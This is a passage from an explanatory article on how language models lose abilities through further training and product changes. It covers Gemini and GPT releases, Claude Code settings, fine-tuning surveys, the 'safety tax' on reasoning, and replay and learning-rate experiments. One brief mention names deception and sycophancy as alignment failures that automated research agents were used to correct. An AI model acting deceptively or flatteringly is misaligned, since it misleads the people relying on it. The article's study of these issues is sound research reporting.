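However, some independent results got worse in June. On LiveBench, a collection of tests with regularly updated questions, the May version had ranked fourth, behind only two versions of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The June version fell below several models that the May version had beaten, including Claude Sonnet 4 and a lower-effort setting of o3. In tests published by Lech Mazur, the May version had ranked first at avoiding invented facts. The June version did substantially worse, although it remained ahead of its main competitors. Some users also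 found the June version more flattering. Google appears to have switched to a harder version of one long-document test in June, so the scores cannot be used to tell whether the model recovered what it had lost on that test.

Gemini's scores are consistent with recovery through further training but do not establish it, because Google did not say whether it trained the June version from the May version or from an earlier checkpoint. If it used a checkpoint from before the May changes, it replaced the damaged weights rather than repairing them.

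### Writing in GPT-5.2 and its successors

At a public meeting with developers in January 2026, a participant raised complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was unwieldy and hard to read compared with that of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," replied Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had limited "bandwidth", had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and sometimes neglected one thing while focusing on another. He hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

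Altman described neglect, which is different from forgetting. If OpenAI neglected writing by training GPT-5.2 on too little good prose, the model might never have learned to write as well as GPT-4.5. It would be forgetting if GPT-5.2 wrote well at an early checkpoint and badly after training on code. Forgetting may also have contributed, but there is no direct evidence for it because OpenAI has not published writing scores for GPT-5.2 checkpoints.

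The evidence that the writing got worse is largely impressions. Wilkins, in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT*, cites a review by data scientist Mehul Gupta, who found a flatter tone, worse translation and less consistent behaviour. Gupta also found that GPT-5.2 lost track of earlier details in contracts and other long documents. Altman's admission makes the complaints about writing more credible, since he had reason to defend the product, but it does not indicate how large the decline was.

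OpenAI addressed the problem in March 2026 with a new model. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes it as a stronger writing partner. The company gave figures for factual accuracy, such as a 26.8% reduction in invented facts on high-stakes questions when the model could search the web. For writing, it offered two short poems about a postman's last day at work, one by the new model and one by GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5.2, and explained why it preferred the new model's poem. This comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI had caught up with GPT-4.5, as Altman hoped.

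GPT-5.3 Instant also had side effects. OpenAI warned that its answers in some languages, such as Japanese and Korean, could still sound stilted. The model's system card, which reports its safety tests, also showed some trade-offs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*. On average, the model was better than GPT-5.1 Instant at catching prohibited content, but it did worse in another comparison. This may be related to OpenAI's effort to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests.

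In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant had become easier to read and more natural, with fewer bullet points and overlong answers. In October, it listed writing among the tasks for its new GPT-6.1 Terra. By then, according to Releasebot, it had removed GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, so ordinary users could no longer compare the new models with the one that had set the standard.

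Complaints continued after these updates. In November 2026, the investment firm Y Combinator invited people to start companies to build models that write better. In its *Requests for Startups*, Jared Friedman argues that models have become worse at writing as they have improved at coding and mathematics, and that they sound more robotic than models from 2024 and 2025. He thinks the problem is structural, because the rewards that make models good at code flatten their voice and style.

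Friedman's explanation is closer to forgetting than Altman's, since it implies that training on code actively damages writing ability and that adding more writing staff or data might not be enough. But Friedman gives no data, and Y Combinator wants to attract founders who believe the large companies have left this opening. OpenAI's claims of progress and Friedman's complaint could both be right if the newest models write better than GPT-5.2 but worse than GPT-4.5.

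*Is AI getting worse at writing?* (Fogarty, 2026) reports that the research company Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that the newer ones used "I'd" far more often. Because the prompts were identical, this is better evidence of a change in style than users' memories. It does not measure quality, since "I'd" can appear in good or bad prose. Researchers could test for a decline in quality by asking readers to compare answers to the same prompts from old and new models without knowing which was which.

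### Changes that need no retraining

A newer model can also score lower because it does less work on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, identified this as a possible explanation for one of its results when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, which by the standard Elo formula means Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra still beat Sol at business workflows (69% against 60%) and at reasoning about professional documents (31% against 27%).

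On the occupational tasks, Astra averaged 24 turns even at its maximum effort setting, while Sol averaged 45. Astra may have stopped before doing as well as it could. Training could have given it this habit, which would be a regression in behaviour without any loss of skill. Making Astra continue for as many turns as Sol would help to distinguish a habit of stopping early from a loss of skill.

Companies can also change how much a model works by altering a setting, without touching its weights. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in its products:

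- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. This should have happened once per session, but a bug made it happen on every later turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
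- On 16 April, it told the models to write no more than 25 words between uses of tools and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final answer. A later test measured a 3% drop in performance from this instruction, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

The second change would have been especially easy to mistake for catastrophic forgetting, because Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed it forgetting things and repeating itself. But its weights had not changed. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were unaffected, so a researcher who ran a benchmark through the API would have found no regression.

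Even Anthropic had difficulty finding the causes, because the three changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company's own tests also did not reproduce the problems at first. Some customers could not check the effort setting themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in April that people who paid for the Pro version of Cowork, another Anthropic product, could not change the default.

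The length instruction was meant to correct a side effect of training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it disclosed that the model tended to be wordy, which helped it with hard problems. The company tried to reduce the wordiness through training, product changes and the system prompt, but the prompt instruction made the model worse at coding, and this regression reached users.

A product name can also cover more than one model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026. In August it revised the model, but only for ordinary conversations. 9to5Mac reported that the version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, stayed the same. A later complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore concern either version, unless the user said which product they were using.

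OpenAI reported that, on financial, medical and legal questions, the revised Sol gave answers containing a factual error 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant did. Because OpenAI made this comparison with a different model and not with the earlier Sol, it cannot show what the August revision improved or damaged.

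## Before-and-after tests of many fine-tuned models

Developers who publish a model's weights often also publish the model they started from, so anyone can run the same test on both. Harmon and colleagues did this with models that other groups trained and released. Thede and colleagues fine-tuned seven models themselves, which let them keep the training settings fixed. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for one kind of training at a time, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning or training to refuse harmful requests.

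### Losses at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks, whose nearly 100 subjects they grouped into nine categories. The table shows some of their results for the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong (forgotten) and from wrong to right (gained), corrected for lucky guesses. The last two columns cover the categories they single out for high losses.

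| Training | Model | Forgotten | Gained | Forgotten, "culture" | Forgotten, "knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Extra pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 9.8 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 20.6 |
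| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 11.7 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker 7B | 12.6 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Reasoning, from an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

After extra pretraining on code, the four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder could no longer correctly answer between 6.4% and 8.0% of the questions. Extra pretraining on mathematics caused larger losses, including 20% of the liberal arts questions. Instruction tuning caused about as much loss in the general Qwen models as the code training did in Qwen2.5-Coder, but it brought larger gains, especially in mathematics, where the models newly answered 16% to 19% of the questions correctly.

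Most models that went straight from a base model to reasoning training gained even more without forgetting more. For example, QwQ forgot slightly less than Qwen's own 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, which has the same base model (5.4% against 6.7%). Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better instruction following.

Results varied most among models that had instruction tuning before they were trained for reasoning. A few passes over a small dataset caused little change. With large datasets, the amount of forgetting seems to have depended on the content. OpenThinker3 and a Nemotron model for reasoning about code both started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen instruction model. OpenThinker3, which was trained on a mixture of subjects, showed 8.4% forgetting, while the Nemotron model showed 17.7%.

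Some of that 17.7% was a failure to follow the answer format. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that models trained to reason about code would put the answer inside a Python program, or reply with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which forgot 21.4%, often ignored the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Reading samples cannot show what share of the losses came from such failures, but the failures make the largest figures in the survey poor estimates of lost knowledge.

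The smaller losses are probably real, not just random variation between runs. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model further trained from QwQ, forgot 1.3% of the questions and gained 1.4%. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this extra training hardly changed the model. If so, those figures roughly show how many answers change by chance, and most other models forgot several times as many. Chance changes may be more common in smaller models, which give more of their answers with low confidence.

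The category names "culture" and "knowledge" are misleading. The only two "culture" tasks are judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and choosing a film similar to some others. "Knowledge" includes two sets of general-knowledge questions, but also counting the objects in a list and answering questions about short stories. Most of the factual questions are in other categories, such as liberal arts, which covers 19 school and professional subjects. Instruction tuning caused the general Qwen models to lose correct answers on only 5% to 9% of the liberal arts questions and 4% to 7% of the science and technology questions.

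Different prompts may also explain part of the high "culture" losses. Harmon and colleagues showed base models a few worked examples to teach them the answer format, but gave instruction-tuned models none. An instruction-tuned model could therefore score lower than its base model because it lacked the examples. The "culture" losses were smaller, at 9% to 12%, between Qwen's base and code models, which both had examples. But OpenThinker3 forgot 16.4% of the "culture" questions, about twice its overall rate, even though neither checkpoint had examples.

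Larger models generally forgot less. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot the answers to 8.5% of the questions, and the 32-billion-parameter one forgot 6.7%. As a share of what each model knew beforehand, the losses were about 17% and 9%, a wider gap because the larger model had known more. "Knowledge" was an exception, with a loss of 6.8% in the smallest model and 23.4% in the one with 14 billion parameters.

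### Knowledge, habits and reliability

Thede and colleagues adapted seven finished chat models to law and, separately, to medicine. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters. For SFT they used 60,000 examples, half from the field and half general. For DPO they used 126,000 pairs of answers, 40% from the field. They trained each model for one pass through the data, then compared it with the original on CapTrack's 52 measures of ability, default behaviour and reliability.

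The average loss was 12.66% under SFT and 2.43% under DPO. These are relative drops from the original model's scores, so they can't be compared with the figures in Harmon and colleagues' survey, which are shares of questions. The two methods had used different amounts of data and different learning rates, so Thede and colleagues repeated the DPO training with SFT's amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. DPO's average loss was still only 2.71%.

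The models might have forgotten less with DPO only because they learned less. This seems unlikely in law, since DPO raised scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, more than SFT did for five of the seven models. In medicine, however, all seven models scored higher after SFT than after DPO on a test of whether a passage describes a cause or only a correlation, and two scored substantially lower after DPO than they had originally.

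The 12.66% average also counts a shorter answer and a forgotten fact in the same way. In most cases, SFT changed habits much more than knowledge. These were the changes, in percent, after SFT on legal data:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1 | −13.5 | −2.9 |
| Covering the relevant information | −0.9 | −14.1 | −18.5 |
| Length of answers | −3.4 | −35.8 | −39.3 |
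| Use of bullet points, tables and emojis | −6.9 | −41.3 | −46.5 |

By comparison, knowledge and basic skills fell by 4.3% in Llama and 11.3% in Gemma, mostly in mathematics and code, and remained stable in Qwen. The models' reasoning also got worse in ways that accuracy does not measure. Llama's solutions had 13.6% fewer steps after SFT, and the steps were less consistent with one another.

Gemma's largest loss, 54.9%, was on tasks with missing information. Thede and colleagues cut off part of a text, asked a question about it, and recorded whether the model attempted an answer. Gemma declined much more often after SFT. CapTrack counts this as forgetting, but declining to answer a question about a missing passage could be an improvement. Thede and colleagues note that many of the models whose habits changed a lot could still perform well with the right prompt.

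Performance across languages is less a matter of taste. In Llama, it fell by as much as 29.4% after SFT, compared with 16.4% in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Even after DPO, it fell by about 9% in Llama, and Llama's score for refusing unsafe requests fell by 7.1%.

Thede and colleagues found no general relationship between model size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more. Model family mattered more than size, and Qwen was the most stable family except in other languages. These results do not necessarily contradict Harmon and colleagues, whose evidence on size comes mainly from the Qwen2.5 family and from questions with a single right answer.

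Companies often add general training data to protect a model from forgetting, but the results here were discouraging. For three medium-sized models, Thede and colleagues replaced the legal data with the same quantity from Tülu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. The models forgot slightly more mathematics and reasoning, although the general data should have reduced forgetting if specialisation was the cause. They handled rephrased questions better and covered more of the relevant information, but became worse at refusing unsafe requests. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects, and for some models and abilities the general data had made forgetting worse.

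In InstructGPT, replaying pretraining text prevented part of the damage. Thede and colleagues also call their general data "replay", but it came from public collections, not from the models' own earlier training. New general examples can themselves change a model by teaching it to answer in someone else's style. The experiment is therefore good evidence that broad data are not automatically safe, but only weak evidence against replaying the original data.

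### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Thede and colleagues also used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1, to train three models on about 41,000 legal examples. For each prompt, GRPO samples several answers and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The average loss was about 4%, closer to DPO's than to SFT's, although Llama became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format.

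Training for reasoning usually uses a stricter reward, such as whether the final answer is correct. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied its side effects in models that process both images and text in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO for 500 steps on problems in mathematics, charts and images. Like many recent reasoning projects, they left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

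The clearest loss was in locating the object that a description refers to, where the score fell from 65.1 to 57.6. The training curve on a perception task dropped below the original model's level after about 100 steps. The score for reading text in images fell slightly, from 39.5 to 38.6. The other seven tests improved, some greatly, such as visual mathematics, which rose from 9.5 to 24.9. Only one of the nine results was a substantial loss, which is much less than the general decline that the paper's introduction suggests.

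Phan and colleagues also tested publicly available reasoning models, and many did worse than ordinary models on perception. At least one of those results looks like a formatting failure. Vision-R1-7B scored zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, where random guessing would score well above that. The same problem can exaggerate gains. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 6.2% on ScienceQA, also multiple choice, before training and above 60% afterwards. Its low initial score must have had some cause other than a lack of scientific knowledge.

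Mixing other data into the reinforcement learning prevented the loss in locating objects. Sampling equally from each source kept the score at 65.2. Phan and colleagues' method, which gives more weight to skills that are still improving or fluctuating, raised it to 67.2 and kept the gains in reasoning. However, the added data included hundreds of thousands of examples of finding a described object, which is close to the skill they were testing. Adding data for an ability did not always protect it, as in CapTrack: they also added examples of reading text in images, but models trained on most of the mixtures scored lower on the test of that skill than the model trained on reasoning alone.

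### The reasoning cost of safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the reverse order, in which a model learns to reason first and a later stage of training damages that ability. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The DirectRefusal dataset put the same short passage of thinking before every refusal, while the SafeChain dataset had long passages of thinking specific to each request. The reasoning score below averages three tests in mathematics and science, and the last column gives the percentage of 1,000 new harmful requests that the model answered harmfully.

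| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal then left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before the reasoning training, and reduced its correct answers on AIME 2024 from 12 out of 30 to 4.

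DirectRefusal may have taught the model to stop thinking early on any question, which would hurt its performance on hard mathematics even if it still had the skill. But the model scored below the original Qwen chat model, which had no reasoning training, so shorter thinking may not explain the whole loss. Measuring how much the model thought about each mathematics problem, and how often it refused to answer, would help to distinguish lost skill from shorter thinking and refusals.

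Huang and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between safety and reasoning, but one model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. When they trained LIMO, another reasoning model, on SafeChain, its score on the science test GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. A third model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text came from a larger model of the same kind as this third one, so Huang and colleagues suggest that training text does less damage when it resembles a model's own output.

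*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the fall in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training, and attributes the whole fall to that training. This is correct for the training as a whole, but it does not show that the safety content caused the fall. Five passes over 1,000 cooking questions with the same short passage of thinking might have harmed mathematics just as much. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one group later achieved a better balance between safety and reasoning by using shorter reasoning in the safety data, although the shortest reasoning did the most damage in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Another group froze the weights most important for reasoning while training the model for safety.

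Some recent safety training appears to cause much less loss of ability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised training methods and data to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The paper reports that the best methods significantly reduced the failures while "largely preserving general capability", which still allows for some loss. The agents were trying to achieve both aims, unlike Huang and colleagues, who used only safety data.

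### Problems solved and then lost during training

Tests at the beginning and end of training miss anything a model learns and loses in between. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for such losses and called them temporal forgetting. They first compared 13 published reasoning models with the models their developers had started from. On an average of 9.5% of all questions, the original model was right and the trained model was wrong. OpenR1-Qwen-7B raised its score on a set of olympiad problems from 42.5% to 56.6%, but it failed some problems that the original had solved, which made up 9.2% of the set.

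Li and colleagues then trained three Qwen models themselves, using both SFT and GRPO, and saved eight checkpoints in each run. Their measure is simple:

temporal forgetting = share solved at any checkpoint − share solved at the last one

The results ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark. The paper's abstract describes these as percentages of the final errors, but the formula and detailed results show that they are percentages of all the questions.

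The highest figures are weak evidence of forgetting. All those above 30% come from GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options. A model that chose answers at random at every checkpoint would get 75% of questions wrong at the last one, and would have got 87% of those wrongly answered questions right at least once in the previous seven. Its temporal forgetting would be 65%, more than Li and colleagues measured in any model. They made each checkpoint give its most likely answer, which removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change in the weights can still change the answer when the model gives several options similar probabilities.

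Lucky guesses matter much less in mathematics, where the model must produce the answer itself. Temporal forgetting ranged from 15% to 19% on the olympiad problems and from 6% to 30% on the easier MATH-500. These figures still include problems that the model could solve only some of the time. Saving more checkpoints would raise the figures, because the model would have more chances to succeed once.

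Sampling from the old checkpoints gives better evidence. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each AIME 2024 problem, either all from the last checkpoint or spread evenly over all eight. Spreading them raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer by more than 19 percentage points. Five answers from different checkpoints did as well as 64 from the last. If the checkpoints had differed only by chance, sampling from the last one alone should have worked about equally well, so training had changed which problems the model was likely to solve.

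That change could be a loss of particular solutions or of variety in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning often reduces variety, which improves the model's first attempt but makes it less likely that at least one of many attempts will work. In either case, the extra correct answers came from older weights, so the method is useful to anyone who has saved the checkpoints but does not show that the final model could solve those problems again.

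### Why earlier studies found heavier losses

Many earlier studies found more severe forgetting than Harmon and colleagues did. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models on one instruction task after another. They concluded that forgetting was general, affecting knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and was more severe in larger models. Harmon and colleagues put the loss at about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

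The training in these studies differed from normal practice. A developer who wants a general assistant mixes many kinds of examples, so training on one skill helps to preserve the others. Luo and colleagues trained their models on the tasks in sequence, so each stage could damage earlier abilities with nothing to correct the damage. Harmon and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since narrow training on code did more damage than training on a mixture of subjects.

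The scoring method does not explain the gap, because Luo and colleagues compared average scores, and counting question by question would have made their losses look larger, at least before correcting for guessing. A weakened ability to follow instructions may explain more of the gap. Harmon and colleagues cite another study, of training on successive tasks, that traced the losses it found mainly to this problem.

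Luo and colleagues also used different models, with up to 7 billion parameters. These included BLOOMZ and mT0, which are much older than the Qwen models in the later surveys. This may also help explain the disagreement about the effect of model size. A small model that scores little better than guessing before fine-tuning has few correct answers to lose, so forgetting can appear to increase with size until the models are good enough for the test to measure losses fairly. Luo and colleagues thought that models with 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently, because they might need smaller changes to learn a new task.

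Harmon and colleagues' survey may also understate forgetting. It covers published models, and developers normally discard a model they ruin in training and try again. Thede and colleagues avoided this selection bias by training every model themselves, without adjusting the settings to suit each one. A company adapting a model for the first time may get results more like theirs.

It is also hard to identify the cause of a loss from published models. The two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models that started from the same Qwen checkpoint were trained on different subjects, but they may also have differed in quantity of data, learning rate and length of training. Any of these differences might have contributed to the gap between 8.4% and 17.7%. The matched comparison of SFT and DPO is more informative because it rules out several of them, though the two methods still need different kinds of data.

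These surveys also don't establish whether a loss is permanent, since few wrong answers contain as clear a sign that the ability remains as the right letter inside a Python program. Some of CapTrack's measures improved again when DPO followed SFT, but Thede and colleagues caution that a model might regain points by padding its answers without regaining the ability.

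## Experiments on which training choices cause the most forgetting

Researchers can isolate the effect of a training choice by training their own models and changing only that choice. This takes many training runs, so most of the models in these experiments are small.

### Model capacity and replay

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues tested whether a nearly full model has to overwrite old knowledge to learn. They cite studies which estimate that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Their model had 6 million parameters, so it could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

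They pretrained one copy of the model on 20 tokens of English text per parameter, or about 120 million tokens, which is roughly the amount that makes the best use of computing power. Another copy got 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish and used replay to protect their English. Before the fine-tuning, they froze a copy of each model and had it generate text. They then penalised the model in training for predicting this text differently from the frozen copy:

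total loss = L_new + λ E[log p_old(x) − log p_new(x)]

L_new is the ordinary loss on Spanish, x is a piece of the generated text, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the frozen copy and the model in training assign to x. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between the two models, which is zero when they make identical predictions. λ sets how much the old predictions count.

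The briefly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained one could improve at Spanish only by losing some English, and λ controlled the trade-off. Changing the order of training would not have helped. When Marek and colleagues trained the same small model on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. A full model therefore differs from the two-weight example, in which one setting of the weights solved both tasks.

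Larger models have more capacity, and they forgot less than smaller models that had reached the same loss on English. With a strong penalty, the smallest and most heavily pretrained models never reached the target for Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data. Replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

Replay also worked on a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. When Marek and colleagues prompted it with only the start-of-text marker, it produced text resembling pretraining data, such as the start of a report on a medical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of this drop, whether the replayed text came from the model itself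 or from Olmo 3's pretraining data.

Replaying text from another source reduced forgetting only with the KL penalty. When Marek and colleagues instead trained the model to predict the Olmo text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that the model then had to learn the new text as well as Verilog, while the KL penalty only required it to keep its old predictions. This may explain why adding public instruction data did so little to prevent forgetting in Thede and colleagues' experiments.

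Only the Verilog test used a model at the scale of a billion parameters. Most of the others used models with 46 million or fewer, and most involved a single new task.

### Longer pretraining

Long pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning well before 17,000 tokens per parameter. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, using the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did about 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the science questions in ARC. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call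 this "catastrophic overtraining".

Springer and colleagues did not find this effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That model saw about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which they cite as an example of long pretraining, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. That ratio falls between the other two, so it is unclear from these results whether models like Llama 3 8B are overtrained.

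Limited capacity is not the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Noise contains nothing to learn, so it cannot have done this damage by using up capacity that old knowledge needed.

They explain the greater fragility with a simplified network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². But it also gives later noise something more to disturb, which adds 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the number of inputs and γ² is the variance of the noise. Learning the feature therefore helps in the long run only if

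σ > 2dγ²

Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. An early feature of strength 2 reduces the loss by 4, and the noise then adds 1, for a net reduction of 3. A later feature of strength 0.2 reduces the loss by only 0.04, and the noise then adds 0.1, so the loss ends up 0.06 higher than if the model had never learned that feature.

The OLMo checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer runs still produced more fragile models. Even when they fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter model at the best learning rate for each new task, long pretraining eventually made it worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks.

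Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the forgetting to the falling learning rate during pretraining. They examined SmolLM3 and Apertus, whose developers kept the rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed level during the constant stage, even as the models were trained on more text, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

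Rofin and colleagues concede that this evidence is correlational. Marek and colleagues ran a more direct test. They pretrained small models on English at different learning rates until they reached the same loss, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, again to the same loss. Models pretrained at higher rates forgot less. Springer and colleagues' controlled results could fit this account too, because a longer run whose learning rate falls to zero spends more steps at low rates. If so, part of the harm that seems to come from training on more text comes from the learning-rate schedule, which developers can change without giving up the text.

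### The learning rate in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, by contrast, a lower learning rate causes less forgetting. A high rate might cause more forgetting only because the model learns more from the new data, so Rofin and colleagues compared models once they had reached the same training loss. They fine-tuned four models, each with about a billion parameters, on conversations, using a range of learning rates. At any given training loss, models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

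Their explanation is that as a step gets longer, the model's internal representations change in proportion, but the improvement in the loss levels off. If half a step gives 75% of the improvement of a full one, it changes the representations a third less per unit of improvement. Many short steps can therefore reach the same loss with less disturbance to what the model had already learned.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, measured the practical effect of the learning rate by training three models on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions, using a low rate of 0.000001 and a high rate of 0.000005. The general score is the average of tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following. All scores are percentages.

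| Model | Medical, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

Training at the high learning rate raised medical scores by 2.4 points on average and lowered general ability by 31 points. Lin and colleagues note that many earlier studies reporting severe forgetting used rates at least this high, so those studies may have exaggerated how much damage specialised training must cause.

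Training targets matter as well. In a separate test on classifying shopping results, models could tolerate the higher rate when the target was only a label, but not when it included reasoning. Lin and colleagues attribute this to "hard" tokens, which the model considers unlikely and which produce the largest updates. A label contains few of them. They therefore tried multiplying each token's loss by

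w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability the model gives the token and τ controls how strongly the weight depends on it. With τ at 1, a token with a probability of 0.9 keeps 90% of its loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 keeps 1%. At the high rate, this raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the medical score from 55.8% to 54.2%. Ordinary training at the low rate was still the better bargain, with almost the same medical score and a general score 19 points higher.

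A low learning rate can also keep the model from learning the new skill as well. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), after ordinary fine-tuning on Galician, a language of north-western Spain, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's in 89% of comparisons, but its scores on four general tests fell by an average of 14.3 points. A lower rate reduced the drop to 0.7 points, but also reduced the share of wins to 77.5%. The paper's own method, which adapts the rate to the training loss, achieved 90% of wins with a drop of 2.4 points.

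A low learning rate also slows training. Marek and colleagues found that once the rate was low enough, lowering it further no longer reduced forgetting, but the number of steps needed to reach the Spanish target kept rising in inverse proportion. Replay removed most of this delay, because mixing English and Spanish text in the same batch let them train at a high rate without the usual loss of English. Developers who cannot use replay have more reason to accept a slow run.

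### Imitation, reinforcement learning and on-policy data

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) using dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with different settings on the same prompts in mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools. It compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping general abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on six general tests hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with SFT, most of all after training on mathematics.

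Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting regardless of the method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model, π₀, and the fine-tuned one, π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

E[KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

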